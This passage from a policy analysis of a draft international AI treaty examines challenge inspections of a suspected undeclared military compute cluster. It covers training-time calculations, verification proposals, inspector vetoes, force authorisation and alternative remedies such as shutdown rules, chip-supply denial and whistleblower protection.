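The reply is on time, but it is not a defence under the original draft. The agency may monitor sensitive military sites more lightly, but no site is exempt, and the definition of a cluster covers every supercomputer. The requested party would be admitting a breach if it said the building held that many chips. It has admitted only that the building is military, and satellites cannot count the chips inside.

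The accuser now requests a challenge inspection. The council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes, and the requested party then has 24 hours to open the site. If there are no further delays, inspectors enter on day 7.

100,000 H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 990 trillion calculations a second, perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations a day. If the party started training on the day of the question, it would pass the treaty's limit in about seven hours. By day 7 it would have performed 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. By day 60, when the Chemical Weapons Convention would normally first allow a special session of all the parties, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁶.

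The accuser could also skip the question and request an inspection at once. Inspectors might then enter on day 2, but the party would already have performed 6.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, almost seven times the limit.

Smaller clusters take longer. The table uses the same speed per chip, and its last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how useful satellites and aircraft are for finding clusters of each size.

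| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the treaty limit (10²⁴) | Time to reach GPT-4's estimated total (2 × 10²⁵) | Are satellites and aircraft useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | Very |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 58 days | Very |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 585 days | Somewhat |
| 100 | 292 days | 16 years | No |
| 16 | 5 years | 100 years | No |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, such as 11.7 days for 1,000 chips to reach the limit. They assume developers use a faster number format and get 50 per cent of the chips' top speed.

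Seven days is enough to stop a run on 1,000 chips before it reaches the limit, if another party raises the matter within about three weeks of the start. A run on 10,000 chips would already have broken the limit, but inspectors could stop it well before it reached GPT-4's total. With 100,000 chips, the procedure can prevent a violation only if it begins before the chips are running, which is feasible because a site of this size takes months to build. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI took about four months to bring 100,000 H100s into operation in Memphis, starting with an existing factory building. A party that sees such a site under construction should therefore ask about it immediately instead of waiting for proof of training.

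Small clusters are more dangerous than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that has held since GPT-4 finished training in 2022, a developer could match it four years later with about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations, which 1,000 chips perform in a week. Such a run would fall below the draft's threshold for a ban, though the party would still have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, but a research ban is even harder to verify than a limit on chips.

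The timetable is better suited to breaches that last. An undeclared cluster is a breach for as long as it exists, and nobody could remove 100,000 chips in 24 hours while officials searched departing vehicles. The party could remove the trained model much more easily, since its weights might fit on a few portable drives. It could also send the weights over a network, and the draft does not mention monitoring or cutting the site's connections.

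### What inspectors could establish

Once inside, inspectors could count the chips and prove that the party had failed to declare them. They would find it harder to prove what the chips had been used for, because the operator could have erased or altered the logs.

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford, that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the calculations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train a large model across many small sites and that states would use AI for highly secret work. They expected verification of detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

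Their main proposal would let a state prove what its computers had done without showing the data to its rival. Equipment in the state's data centre would record hashes of the data processed there, including the model and its code. The state would later load the real data into a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Some leading AI chips already have security features that could support this. The alternative is to put special equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues think this equipment might take only months to develop, but they acknowledge many open questions about how costly and difficult it would be to use on a large scale.

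Such a system would answer part of the military objection, because a government could keep its computers' work secret and still show that they had not trained a forbidden model. But the system would have to be in place before the dispute, because inspectors who arrive later cannot create a trustworthy record of past calculations. Undeclared buildings would have no such equipment, so Harack and colleagues see satellites and intelligence work as essential for finding them, even though these methods cannot reliably show what computers are calculating.

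### Where a party could still refuse

The draft does not specify a consequence for missing the five-day deadline. The accuser can go to the council, as it could after an evasive answer. The council can penalise a party once it finds a violation, but the draft leaves open whether a missed deadline is one. By contrast, the draft expressly makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation that goes to the council. If the agency does not respond to a planned training run within 30 days, its silence counts as approval.

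The majority requirement also helps the requested party. Article X requires the approval of "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of its 15 members. If all ten elected members abstained, as the Security Council's elected members did on Russia's complaint in 2022, the inspection would fail even if all five permanent members supported it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, abstentions would let the inspection go ahead. The draft also does not bar the requested party from voting on its own case.

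The draft improves on the Convention in one respect. The council can consider an inspection based on an analysis by the agency's own staff, so a government does not always have to make the accusation. But the members still have to vote, and a government unwilling to accuse a powerful state may be equally unwilling to vote against it.

Even after a vote, the requested party has to approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors the parties have accepted in advance, which should prevent most disputes when inspectors arrive. But the draft has no rule for a party that accepts nobody or withdraws its approval. The danger is realistic, since in September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a party can object to inspectors in advance but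 cannot remove them from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. An AI treaty could copy this rule and also require each party to keep enough accepted inspectors on the list to form a team.

The limit of 20 inspections a year is a smaller problem, because governments have been reluctant to request any challenge inspections. A limit may also reassure governments that fear harassment. The limit would matter more if a party spread its chips over many small sites.

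### Who should inspect?

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analysed the same dataset on past treaties as Chennery and colleagues, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. International bodies carry out 47 per cent of the verification mechanisms in agreements with many parties, about ten times their share in two-party agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, because many states cannot easily coordinate inspections of one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

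That conclusion is sensible, but the data support it less firmly than the tenfold difference suggests. Chennery and colleagues found that parties still inspect each other in 53 per cent of the mechanisms in agreements with many parties. The figures also describe how governments designed their treaties and don't measure how well the inspections worked. The preference for neutral inspectors is clearer in challenge verifications, which most closely resemble the case of the undeclared cluster.

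Chennery and colleagues also found that international inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while parties that inspect each other examine particular items in more depth. An AI inspectorate would need both, because it would have to search a large site for chips and then find out how the operator had used them. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with two-party oversight of AI laboratories while they prepare an international inspectorate, which may be the more practical order.

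Staffing inspections would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who only count chips do not need a senior engineer's expertise, but those who judge whether a training log is false probably do.

### Does authorising force help?

The drafters argue that states would use force against a project they believed could kill everyone, whether or not a treaty said so. Stating this in the treaty would make the threat clearer to a government that wrongly thought superintelligence would benefit it. Unlike an unwritten threat, the treaty could also limit the use of force, for example by forbidding the occupation of territory and requiring an attack to stop once the agency confirmed that the danger was over.

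These are serious arguments if the danger is as great as the drafters believe. But under the draft each party judges the evidence for itself, and the war in Iraq showed how badly governments can misread a refusal. The draft has no rule on whether silence counts as "credible evidence". A party may attack over an undeclared cluster only if the activity there aims at superintelligence. Unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to have that aim, but the attacker would still need evidence of the training.

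The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties. Parties might argue that they had consented to such attacks in advance, but that argument would not cover a state outside the treaty.

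The threat of force could also discourage disclosure. The draft requires each party to register the location, type and number of the chips in its clusters and to update the data every 90 days. Its annotations note that concentrating chips at a few sites makes them easier to strike, and cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's enrichment plants as an example. A government would therefore be giving a list of targets to states that the treaty allows to bomb those sites under certain conditions. Iran has already used a similar argument to keep inspectors out.

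The register may add little to this danger for large sites. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so an attacker would usually know about a cluster of 100,000. The register would reveal more about smaller sites and about military computers in ordinary buildings. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in movable containers, which inspectors could check and monitor before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. This would give armed forces some protection from attack, unless the monitoring system reported its location.

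A compliant state under threat has a strong reason to admit inspectors if their findings will protect it, but the draft does not promise that protection. The procedure is meant to be fast enough that other parties will wait for a ruling, but no article obliges them to. A better rule would forbid an attack while a party was answering questions and admitting inspectors on time. A government afraid of superintelligence might find even seven days too long, since 100,000 chips could do more calculations in that time than OpenAI used for GPT-4. It would have less reason to object if the suspected site were switched off.

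The threat is also least credible against the states most able to build superintelligence. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and neither would be likely to accept an attack on its data centres as legitimate just because a treaty required it to, so Article XII would mostly threaten weaker countries. The drafters assume that leaders would accept their treaty only after recognising the danger of extinction. Such leaders might show more restraint, but they would also have less reason to break the treaty.

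### Would other remedies work better?

A treaty could deal with the military site by extending a rule that the draft already applies to declared clusters. If the agency cannot be sufficiently sure that a cluster's chips are not being used for prohibited purposes, the party must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment check that they stay off. Like the IAEA's Board under paragraph 19, the agency can act without proving misuse. If the rule also covered suspected sites, a party that refused access to a building would have to switch off the computers inside until it agreed on terms of access. Other governments could check that the computers at a large site were off, because running chips give off heat that satellites can usually detect.

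The party could still refuse, perhaps because its armed forces depended on the computers. But it could no longer argue that it was only protecting secrets, since switching off the computers would reveal none. The shutdown would have to start before the question was asked, or soon after, to prevent a fast run. It would not work for a small cluster if satellites could not distinguish its heat from that of other equipment.

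Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring the main method and use inspections to investigate anything unusual. Their proposed network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of rented computing. Past treaties offer some support, since international inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. Monitoring would also reveal a refusal sooner, because the agency would notice within hours if a declared site stopped sending data.

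However, an undeclared site sends no data. To find it, the agency would have to notice missing chips or unexplained electricity use. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the agency could start with many chips unaccounted for. It would also need the cooperation of governments whose satellites and other national technical means it relied on. The draft forbids parties to interfere with these means or hide from them. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which has many parties but is not in force, already forbids such interference, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues found clauses like the draft's only in two-party agreements and consider them new for a treaty with many parties.

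They also suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This would overcome the reluctance that has kept governments from using the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of electricity, and a trigger based on power use alone might send inspectors to them. A few false alarms could use up the 20 inspections allowed each year. The trigger should therefore require two kinds of evidence, such as high power use and missing chips, and routine visits should not count towards the limit.

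A rule that inspections go ahead unless the council stops them would be simpler to adopt. If the three-quarters rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention applied to a 15-member council, the party facing inspection would need 12 votes to prevent it, so abstentions would help the accuser. A passive council could no longer hold up an inspection, but parties might still be reluctant to request one, so the rule would work best if agency staff could also request inspections. The United States and China might reject the rule because neither could be sure of blocking an inspection of its own military sites.

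If a party does not answer by the deadline, a treaty could establish a presumption that the site contains an undeclared cluster until the party shows otherwise. This is narrower than presuming that the party is building superintelligence, and it fits the evidence better because innocent states sometimes refuse too. A party could avoid the presumption by replying on time that the site is military, so the presumption should also apply when a party refuses an inspection or declines to switch off the site. The agency should be able to reverse the consequence if the party turns out to be innocent, which rules out an attack.

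Loss of chip supply would meet that condition. Under the draft, the agency must authorise every transfer of AI chips and normally approves transfers between parties. A treaty could automatically change the default to refusal for a party that missed a deadline, much as CITES members stop trading with countries that fail to report. This penalty could be powerful because few companies control the supply. According to the draft's annotations, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

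But losing the supply of new chips would affect a party slowly. Clusters already running would keep working, and the party might finish its training long before it needed more chips. China makes some AI chips, and the United States is home to NVIDIA, so the penalty would be strongest against countries that depend on imports. The penalty would be immediate if chips needed regular permission from several parties to keep working. Scher and colleagues mention this idea as a way to deter withdrawal, but it could work equally well against a refusal to provide data. Harack and colleagues warn that new chip functions like this would take years to spread and that buyers could hardly be sure they had no hidden purpose. A government might also fear that its rivals would switch off chips that its hospitals or armed forces relied on.

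Whistleblowers can provide information even if their government does not. The draft forbids retaliation against them, cancels secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting, and requires parties to offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size from 16 H100-equivalents upwards, including those satellites cannot find. A technician at the military site could say whether the computers were training a model or running an existing one.

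A government that hides a cluster will probably not protect the person who reveals it, so an offer of asylum matters more than the government's promise not to retaliate. But people who work at a military site may be unable to leave the country, and a small project can choose a few loyal staff. A tip may also be false or come from a rival's intelligence service, so the agency would need to check it before acting. Checking would be easier if the informant named a building, a power line or a delivery that others could look for.
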